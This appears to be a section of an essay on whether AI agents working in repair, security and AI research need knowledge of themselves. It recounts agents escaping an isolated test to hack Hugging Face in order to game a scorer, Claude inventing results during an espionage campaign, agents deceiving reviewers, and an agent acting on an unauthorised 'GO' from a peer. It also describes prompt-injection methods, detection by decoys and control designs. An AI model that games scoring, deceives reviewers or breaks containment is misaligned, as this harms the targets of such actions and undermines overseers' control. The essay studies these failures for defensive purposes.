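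The other school would tell the agent its limits and have separate software enforce them. If the agent isn't told, it will work out many of the limits anyway, possibly incorrectly, and waste time doing so. It can also obey limits that no software enforces, but only if it knows them. On this view, if an engineer feels safe only while the agent doesn't know its limits, the enforcement has a weakness that the engineer should fix.

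Separating facts that restrict an agent from facts that give it new abilities reduces the disagreement. A rule against changing the payment database restricts the agent, and mostly helps only if the agent knows about it. A password or the address of an unrelated server gives the agent more that it could do. By default, the engineer should disclose the first kind of fact and withhold the second. Anthropic roughly follows this pattern when it tells its testers to state the full scope of the task and keep the keys out of the agent's reach.

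An instruction that limits an agent can also reveal information to it. From "Stay out of the machine fin-2", the agent learns that fin-2 exists and is probably important. "Work only on the payment and checkout services" sets the same boundary without mentioning fin-2. The agent can follow either instruction without knowing what it is or which account it uses, so an agent can have clear limits with very little self-locating knowledge.

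The case for secrecy is strongest for the monitoring and the rest of the network layout, which the agent may not need for a particular repair. The engineer can still measure how much withholding these details slows repairs, by planting the same faults in a copy of the shop's systems and having the agent fix them with and without the disputed details. The engineer can reasonably withhold the addresses if doing so adds one minute to the average repair, but should probably provide a map of the services if repairs take twenty minutes longer without it.

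## Cybersecurity: AI agents as attackers and as targets

Unlike repairing a payment service, security work involves an opponent. That opponent may now be another AI agent, and it may also try to take over the security agent. But much of the work is looking for mistakes in programs, which an agent can do without any concept of AI systems, including itself.

The table lists rough grades for six security jobs on both kinds of self-reference, assuming the company can set up the work as described.

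| Job | Subject: AI systems of the agent's kind | Setting: the agent's own rights, limits and traces |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | Absent, unless the code belongs to an AI agent | Absent, if the agent works on a copy |
| Patching flaws | Absent, with the same exception | Removable at little loss, if someone else installs the patch |
| Testing a network's defences | Absent, unless the test must imitate an AI attacker | Knowledge of the limits not removable, but the third person is enough |
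| Watching for intruders | Removable with a loss, if intruders may be AI agents | Removable at little loss, by labelling the agent's activity |
| Responding to an attack | Removable with a loss, if the intruder may be an AI agent | Removable with a loss, if a broker replaces the credentials |
| Securing AI agents | Knowledge of the type not removable | Self-locating knowledge removable with a loss, by moving checks into the harness |

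### Source code, tests and proofs

Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space of 64 characters without checking its length. A longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to that space, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. An agent can find the flaw by reading the code, confirm it by entering a name that is too long, and fix it by adding a check. The best action at each step doesn't depend on which account the agent uses or what kind of system the agent is, so knowing these facts doesn't help it do the job.

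DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a public competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. The systems found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws DARPA had planted and patched 43 (61%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. Each system had a limited computing budget, but fixed rules can divide up a budget without a model of the system itself, just as they divide up a chess program's time.

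Agents did less well on some benchmarks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the best scores available in February 2026. The best score was 28.9% on CyberGym, which gives an agent a whole project and asks for an input that triggers a flaw somewhere in it, and 22.3% on SEC-bench, which tests security patches. These scores are already old, and in July OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in software that companies were using every day. But the difficulty Zhuo and colleagues describe is still relevant. To solve a CyberGym task, an agent has to follow data through a large program and work out which conditions lead to the flaw, and knowing more about itself wouldn't help with that.

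The same is true of generating tests. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to a program and records which ones make it crash. Somebody first has to write a small piece of code to connect the fuzzer to each part of the program. Google had language models write this code for its OSS-Fuzz service and reported in November 2024 that the resulting tests had uncovered 26 new flaws, including one in the encryption software OpenSSL.

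A proof can cover every possible input, including those that no test tries. To prove that the program above never writes past its 64 characters, an agent states this property in a formal language and writes a proof of it. A separate program then checks every step, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. AutoVerus, a 2024 system that uses language models to prove properties of Rust programs, succeeded on more than 90% of 150 tasks, though the programs were small.

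An agent may learn about itself from source code. If a company asks an agent to check the credential broker that serves the agent's own account, the code will show how the broker limits that account. The agent can do this job without recognizing that the account is its own, but not without learning those limits.

### Testing, watching and responding

A penetration tester tries to break into a network with its owner's permission. An agent that does this has to know which machines it may attack, as Anthropic's test incidents in July 2026 showed. The owner can state this scope in the third person ("the test covers machines A to F"). The agent must also list the accounts and files it creates during the test so somebody can remove them, and the harness can compile this list from the agent's commands.

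An agent that watches for intruders will find its own activity in the logs. Suppose it opens 3,000 files every night to look for signs of tampering. Labelling this activity as authorised keeps the agent from mistaking it for an intruder's. But an intruder who steals the agent's credentials gets the same label, and somebody then has to establish which requests came from the agent. Software can do this by comparing the log with the harness's record of the agent's commands, so even here the agent doesn't have to know which account is its own.

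An agent responding to an attack has a similar problem. When an intruder has stolen many credentials, the company has to replace all of them, possibly including the agent's own. If the agent cancels its own access first, it can't replace the rest. A broker can replace the credentials in a safe order, but somebody has to build it before the attack, and it can make only the replacements its designers foresaw.

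The larger difficulty in these two jobs is that the intruder may be an AI agent. Two well-documented attacks suggest what such an intruder is like.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful of them.

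Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked on a stage of the attack for one to four hours, while its human operators spent two to ten minutes on it.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. This hindered the attackers, who had to check its claims. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. These figures come from Anthropic, which could see only the part of the campaign that ran through Claude.

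The group got Claude to cooperate by lying to it about its situation. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was taking part in defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. An agent has to know something about whom it is working for to refuse a job because the people giving the orders have no right to give them. Nobody can deceive an agent about a situation it doesn't represent, which could count in favour of self-omission, but the operators would not have needed to deceive such an agent, since it would have had no such grounds for refusing.

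A similar case followed GTG-1002. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an October 2026 Microsoft report on a large state-backed campaign that used an AI agent called ARTEX.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the attack took place between July 9 and July 13.

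OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They identified 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board and sent 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

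OpenAI then locked away the research model that had done most of the damage and delayed some of its training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the monitoring it uses now would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know about it.

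METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as properly found. An agent that didn't know about the scoring would not have had this reason to attack. Knowing about the scorer also doesn't help anyone exploit a program, so self-omission should start with this sort of fact.

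But OpenAI could hardly have kept it from these agents. Once they had reached the internet, some of them read ExploitGym's paper and code, which describe the scoring. They were also wrong about their own situation, because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used didn't make the check they were worried about. The attack therefore could not have improved their scores.

### Predicting an AI intruder

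According to Hugging Face, a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and the main difference was speed (Willison, 2026). During GTG-1002's busiest periods, Claude made several requests per second. In the July attack, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, which would take a person about 47 hours at ten seconds each. The company used AI agents to read the log, which took hours instead of the usual days.

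Defenders must also expect an AI intruder to keep going after failures that would discourage a person, even when the attack is no longer worth the trouble. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the attack, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

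Their errors are partly predictable too. Claude reported credentials that didn't work, so an agent like it may act on false findings. OpenAI's agents sometimes got in each other's way, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause. These agents also showed some caution by marking every destructive command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud systems as a trial run, which simulates the command without carrying it out.

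Defenders can learn more about an intruder from decoys, which are fake services that no honest user has a reason to visit. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that require a visitor to write something before it gets what it is looking for. One decoy hands over credentials only after the visitor describes a proposed change. Software then compares the wording and organisation of the text with samples from known models and picks the closest match. Combined with the names that agents gave when a decoy asked which model they were, this identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A separate test identified the right harness out of four in 92% of cases. The agents' writing still helped to identify them when the researchers told them to give a false name.

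It is less clear how well decoys protect a network. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a system that has decoys with an equally well secured one that doesn't. Attackers also learn to predict defenders. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that recognised decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the typical signs, but in only 19% without the list.

A defending agent that runs on the same model as the intruder can also predict the intruder's actions by asking itself what it would do with the same goal and the same view of the network. The same training shaped both agents, so the prediction may include habits that nobody has described. Anthropic's investigators had a defender of this kind when they used Claude to analyse data from the GTG-1002 campaign, which Claude had largely carried out. But the defender won't expect a trick that doesn't occur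 to it, and an intruder that runs on a different model may well use that trick.

Both methods can work without the defending agent knowing which model it is. A security team can run a second copy of the model in a replica of the network, give it the attacker's goal and record what it does. The defending agent then gets a list of likely next moves, or a note from the matching software that the intruder resembles "model 7", and can use either without learning that it is model 7 itself. But the list has to be made before the intruder acts, and an intruder that replaces failed approaches within seconds may soon do something that isn't on it. The defender would then have to reason about the intruder directly, which requires knowing how such systems behave.

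### Should defenders teach agents to hack?

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build AI agents that attack. Their argument starts from the economics of attacks. Suppose a successful attack earns $10,000. If a human specialist costs $5,000 per target, attacking is profitable only if more than half of the attempts succeed. If an agent costs $2 per target, it is profitable if more than one in 5,000 attempts succeeds. An attacker could then spend $20,000 attacking 10,000 small organisations that attackers used to ignore, succeed against ten of them and earn $100,000.

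The paper then argues that developers' safeguards won't prevent this. Filtering the training data doesn't remove a model's general ability to reason about programs. An attacker who has a copy of the model can undo its training to refuse, and can run it where nobody filters its outputs or controls who uses it. Conventional defensive tools look for flaws but struggle to predict how attackers will exploit them. The paper therefore recommends that defenders test agents' attacking skills across every stage of an attack, train agents to find flaws in real software, and confine these agents to audited practice networks. Defenders should then transfer what these agents learn to separate agents that can only defend.

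Hugging Face's experience partly supports this. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing the attackers' commands because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The attackers had no such restrictions, but Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

However, the attack itself is a serious objection to the plan. OpenAI was doing roughly what Zhuo and colleagues recommend, measuring agents' attacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the agents got out. OpenAI has since found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and system prompt of its public product. Better containment is therefore possible, but defenders who train attacking agents have to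 be able to contain them, and a practice network that is safe for this year's model may not contain the next one.

The plan also assumes that the defender's agent resembles the attacker's. Pasquini and colleagues distinguished 15 models by their behaviour, so a defender who trains one attacking agent may be poorly prepared for the others. This matters less for finding flaws, since a flaw exists regardless of who finds it first. For most organisations, it is probably safer to spend the money on finding and fixing flaws, and to leave training attacking agents to a few well-equipped laboratories.

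The last step of the plan is useful for self-omission. An attacking agent needs to know about systems like itself when it imitates an AI intruder, but a defending agent given only a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it can write the patch without knowing that AI agents exist.

### Prompt injection

Securing AI agents is the security job with the most self-reference, largely because of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, written so that the agent will obey it. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's description that tells AI systems to download and run a certain program. If the assistant obeys, the program runs with whatever access the assistant has.

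This is possible because the harness adds whatever the agent reads to the same prompt as the user's request. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to treat the parts differently, but nothing guarantees that a model will do so.

To resist prompt injection, an agent has to treat the same words differently depending on where they come from. "Send the report to Dana" is an order if the user writes it, but if it appears in an email that the agent is summarising, it is only part of the email's content. Because the wording is identical, the agent can tell the two cases apart only by knowing whom it works for and how that person's instructions reach it, which are facts about its own situation. An agent can't apply the rule that AI agents should obey only their users unless it can tell which of the people in its text is its user.

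An agent without a self-model may still follow instructions planted in a page it reads. It wouldn't take itself to be "the AI system reading this page", but a planted instruction doesn't have to mention its reader. A model trained to follow instructions may obey the words "forward this message" without considering whom they address.

A similar failure occurred between two agents in the July attack. One agent noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and continued, although the second had no more authority than the first.

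Security agents are especially exposed because they read text that attackers have written. An attacker can put instructions in a username or web address that will later appear in logs, or in the comments of a program, so even source-code analysis is not completely safe. An agent that can only write a report about a copy of the code will probably, at worst, fail to report a flaw, but one that can also run commands on live systems can do much more damage.

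### How often injections succeed

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents handled during office work, banking and travel booking. The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents of the time. A separate detector that checked incoming material for planted instructions reduced this to 8%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an instruction planted in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

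The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families.

Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. But the competition made attacks easier than usual, because attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The organisers have repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

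### Moving the separation into the harness

If models can't reliably tell instructions from other text, the harness can partly compensate. Dehghantanha, like Pirch and colleagues, treats the model as untrusted and assumes it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The harness should therefore check each action before carrying it out. For example, it could let the agent send files only to addresses the user has typed.

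CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Dana the report she requested in her last email. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, works out which report Dana wants and sends it to her. The second model reads the email and names the report, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that breaks the company's rules.

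If an attacker has planted "send the customer list to this address" in the email, that instruction may change the second model's output, but it can't add a step to the program. The model could still name the wrong report, in which case the rules have to prevent the assistant from sending Dana something she shouldn't see. Neither model has to distinguish the user's instructions from anyone else's, because the first receives only the user's and the second can't act on any. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. An assistant can therefore do this kind of work without self-locating knowledge, though its completion rate is about seven percentage points lower.

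The loss is greater when an agent can't plan until it has read the untrusted material. An agent responding to an attack must read a log before deciding which machine to examine next, and the intruder may have written part of that log. The engineer can limit the agent to a short list of harmless steps, such as fetching another log, and require a person's approval for any other step. But that person may take ten minutes to answer, during which an intruder making several requests per second can make more than a thousand.

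## AI research: studying, training and judging systems of one's own kind

Unlike patching a web server, most AI research requires an agent to know what an AI system is, because AI systems are what it studies, trains and tests. But the agent might still treat every model as separate from itself, even models much like it, just as human researchers know a great deal about language models without being one. Whether this works depends on how closely the object of the research is related to the agent. The table orders seven jobs from the most distantly related object to the most closely related.

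| Job | Useful knowledge of the type | Fact about this agent that could change the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up numerical code | None | None |
| Cleaning training data | How models memorise test questions | Which texts its own model wrote, if the rules exclude them |
| Training a small, unrelated model | How models learn | Whether a ban on copying certain models covers its own answers |
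| Testing a model of its own family | How such models fail | That it may share the model's blind spots |
| Judging answers that include its own | How models go wrong in answers that look good | Which answers are its own |
| Improving its own harness | How models use tools | Which copy of the harness is running it |
| Training its successor | How models learn and fail | That its own flaws may pass to the successor |

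Limits on time and computing power matter in every row, but the harness can usually handle them.

### Code and data

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every model it releases. Each model gets code for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for errors. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how much faster real training would get.

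The best change to the code depends on the chip and the calculation. An agent could do this job without knowing that the code trains an AI model.

Cleaning data takes more knowledge of this type of system. An agent may have to remove test questions from web pages, because a model trained on those questions could score well from memory. To do this, the agent has to know which tests exist and how models memorise text. If the rules also exclude text by the agent's own model, someone has to know which model that is. But the agent can remove pages labelled "written by model 7" without knowing that it is model 7.

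### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of training small models from other developers to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, obeying prompt injections, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). One of these models, Google's Gemma 2 2B, states facts correctly when asked plainly but contradicts itself under pressure.

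Four agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored it. The result went to a shared forum and leaderboard. The agent then began its next attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried.

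The score measures how far training moves a model from its untrained result toward a perfect one. For example, if a perfect result is 1, a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). They also helped on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, and the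 human ideas closed 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Both used the same core idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question.

The methods also made all ten trained models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost abilities did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

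For most of this work, the agents needed to know how language models learn, but nothing about themselves. An agent could use the notes from its earlier sessions just as well if it took them for a colleague's. Forum posts are equally useful whoever wrote them. (They did seem to matter: without the forum, the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though in a single run.)

One rule did depend on a fact about the agent. The agents' instructions banned training data copied from "a larger or frontier model", and Opus 4.8 is itself a frontier model (one of the most capable available). An agent that didn't know this might have written the training examples itself and broken the rule without realising it. The monitor guarded against this because its own rules explicitly excluded data from the agent. Clearer wording would also help, since an agent can follow "use only the target model's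 answers and fixed templates" without knowing what kind of model it is.

Chen and colleagues report that another check afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. Knowing about the reviewer helped these agents cheat, but hiding the reviewer from them would have been difficult, because an agent whose method fails the review has to change the method before it can run.

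Opus 4.8 also did much of the monitoring, so copies of the same model were checking each other. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning.

Anthropic had already tried a less routine problem in the spring. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

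### Testing relatives

An agent that tests a model of its own family may have a good idea of where to look for failures, but it may also overlook mistakes it makes itself. This also matters for ordinary code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, though line counts measure quantity rather than quality. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before Anthropic accepts them, so Claude mostly reviews code that Claude wrote.

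Anthropic calculates that code reviews by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But it attributes that code to its engineers, so the result doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes. To test this, the company could plant typical Claude errors in a copy of the code and compare Claude's reviews with those of another developer's model. If the other model found more of the errors, a manager could assign the reviews to that model. Neither model would need to know whose code it was reviewing.

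### Judging answers that include one's own

AI researchers often use a language model as a judge because people don't have time to read many thousands of answers. Self-preference is such a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models both recognise and favour their own text, and that models that recognise it better also favour it more. Their experiments used summaries of news articles.

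If a model judges its own answers, even a modest bias toward them can mislead a researcher. Suppose models A and B are equally good, both answer 1,000 questions, and A judges the answers. On 800 questions one answer is clearly better, and each model wins 400. On the other 200 the answers are equally good, but A picks its own 60% of the time. A wins by 520 to 480, and the researcher may conclude that A is the better model.

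Later work suggests that the early studies exaggerated models' bias toward their own answers. A strong model may be right to prefer its own answers, so more recent studies look at cases where the judge's answer is the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge may still choose its own bad answer by guessing, because a model that answers a question badly often finds the question hard, and so also finds it hard to judge other answers. They therefore had the judge also assess another model's bad answer to the same question, and counted only the extra support that the judge gave its own.

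The correction makes a large difference. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answer an average probability of 39.1% of being the better one when it was the worse one. It gave other models' equally bad answers only 6.8 percentage points less. For Gemma 2 9B the difference was 22.9 points, so some judges seem to be biased. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies using 16 models, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

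Recognition still seems to play a part. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to predict which outputs were their own. On a set of programming tasks, the self-preference ratio (1 means no bias) was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and lower for those they didn't. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because a judge may also be more likely to claim an answer as its own if it likes it.

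An experiment with labels comes closer to showing a cause of self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, judges gave their own work an average score of 5.16 when it was correctly labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was falsely attributed to another model. In a separate experiment using material with no traces of any model's style, self-preference was no longer significant after adjusting for the quality of the material and the strictness of the judges.

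A judge may therefore do better if it doesn't know which answer is its own. Knowing a fact can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, because it can always ignore the fact, but these models don't ignore it. The researcher who chose the judge, however, needs to know. In the example, a researcher who knows that A is both contestant and judge can bring in a third model, or have B judge the answers as well. If B favours itself as much as A does, the average result is 500 to 500.

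Not knowing that it is one of the systems being compared does harm an agent's work if the agent arranges the judging itself. Suppose an automated researcher has to compare models A and B but hasn't been told that it is A. It may decide to grade the answers itself to save time. It can see why another model should grade them only if it knows that some of the answers are its own. This is the clearest case in AI research where self-locating knowledge changes the right action. The harness can make that knowledge unnecessary by always assigning a judge unrelated to the contestants, as long as such a judge is available and good enough. Removing the names from the answers is less reliable, since the judge may recognise its own style.

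Anthropic has used Claude to judge Claude's suggestions in a study of how research is done. It collected 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice in 64% of cases. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated this with 127 moments when the person had made a good choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't favor Claude regardless of quality, but it might still favor Claude when the two options are close in quality.

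### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some agents work on their own harness, the software around their language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The original Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. They change only the harness and leave the underlying language models as they are.

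The process starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the agent failed and proposes one improvement. The agent then makes this change to its own code, producing a new agent that joins the archive if it can still edit code. The old agent stays in the archive.

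After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included an editing tool that can replace a single passage rather than a whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts and chooses the best. These scores are no longer impressive, since the latest models come close to the maximum on SWE-bench.

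When the original agent did all the rewriting, the best score was only 39.0%. This might seem to show that an agent benefits from knowing that it is working on itself. But the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that improved agents are better at editing code, including the code of agents. (The full version also cost about $22,000 to run and the limited one about $10,000.)

The agent did not have to recognise the code as its own in either version. o1 receives a prompt that refers to the system as "the coding agent", and has to describe the change in a way that any software engineer could follow. The agent then receives this description like any other programming task. Steven Byrnes has similarly suggested asking an AI about itself in the third person.

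An agent that changes the harness currently running it can leave itself unable to continue or to undo the damage. In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, so nearly half of such changes might disable an agent that made them directly to its running harness. Their agents don't need to know which copy is running them, because the archive keeps every working version and a bad change ruins only the new one.

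Later systems make this separation harder to maintain. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while using them to solve a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite the procedure for improving agents. Such an agent could presumably also rewrite instructions that refer to it in the third person. If it scored better with "this is your own code" in its instructions, the process would tend to keep that version. A designer who wants to preserve self-omission therefore has to put the instructions, as well as the archive, where the agent can't change them.

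### Helping to build the next version

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes the coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI staff used early versions to debug the training run, adapt the harness and diagnose test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because some other software companies already use AI for similar work.

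Most of these jobs resemble the payment repair. An early version can use the code and the logs to find out why a cache rarely contains what the harness needs. Knowing that the harness will run its successor doesn't help. In a similar case from Anthropic's account, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

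In one of OpenAI's examples, the model comes closer to judging itself. A researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn than its predecessor. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple rules to count clarifying questions and pleased or displeased replies, applied them to the session logs, and reported that people were happier with the new agent. Anyone can check such rules, so they leave less room for self-preference than a judge's vote. But the model still chose what to count, so another model or a person should check that choice.

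Chen and colleagues also had a weaker Claude model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on tests of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with its full training, closed 72%. The data set from the best attempt had only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public sources.

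For this job, too, Sonnet 5 could mostly treat Opus 4.8 as an unrelated model. It had to identify the behaviours to correct and examples that might correct them. But an agent that writes training examples may put its own mistakes into them, and a grader from the same family may miss those mistakes. A researcher who knows that the models are related can have an unrelated model or a person check a sample.

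An agent can less easily treat every model it studies as unrelated to itself when its research changes it. Suppose a company updates its agent every week using the best training method the agent has found, and the agent also grades the results. Last week's model scored 70 and this week's scores 74. If the updated agent would also give last week's answers 74, the grading has changed and the answers haven't improved. An agent that doesn't recognize that the update affected its own grading will report progress that didn't happen. The company can prevent this by having the same old version grade every model, without telling the agent why.

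An agent may also have a stake in the result. Suppose its report will decide which of two training methods the company uses on the agent itself. The agent doesn't need to know this, because an honest report is the same whichever model the method is for. But if it would rather keep its present goals, knowing gives it a reason to favour the method that changes them least. The 39 cases of cheating in the August study suggest that this risk is worth taking seriously, since those agents stood to gain only a better score. The company should therefore keep the agent from learning that it is the model to be trained, if it can. That may be difficult, because an agent that trains its successor will probably have to read the successor's training data and earlier test results, which may well reveal the model family.

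## Whether an AI can know about AI systems without recognising itself among them

An agent that trains or tests models of its own kind can often treat them as unrelated to itself, but what it learns about AI systems in general might eventually lead it to notice that it is one. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed a system that would never notice this, however much it learned.

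### Byrnes's oracle

The oracle only predicts, learning to fill in hidden parts of a large body of data, such as everything on the internet, from the rest. Language models learn in much the same way, and one of Byrnes's examples is a future descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. To predict well, the oracle needs a detailed world model that covers people, companies and computers, but nothing in that model is specially marked as "me" or "my action".

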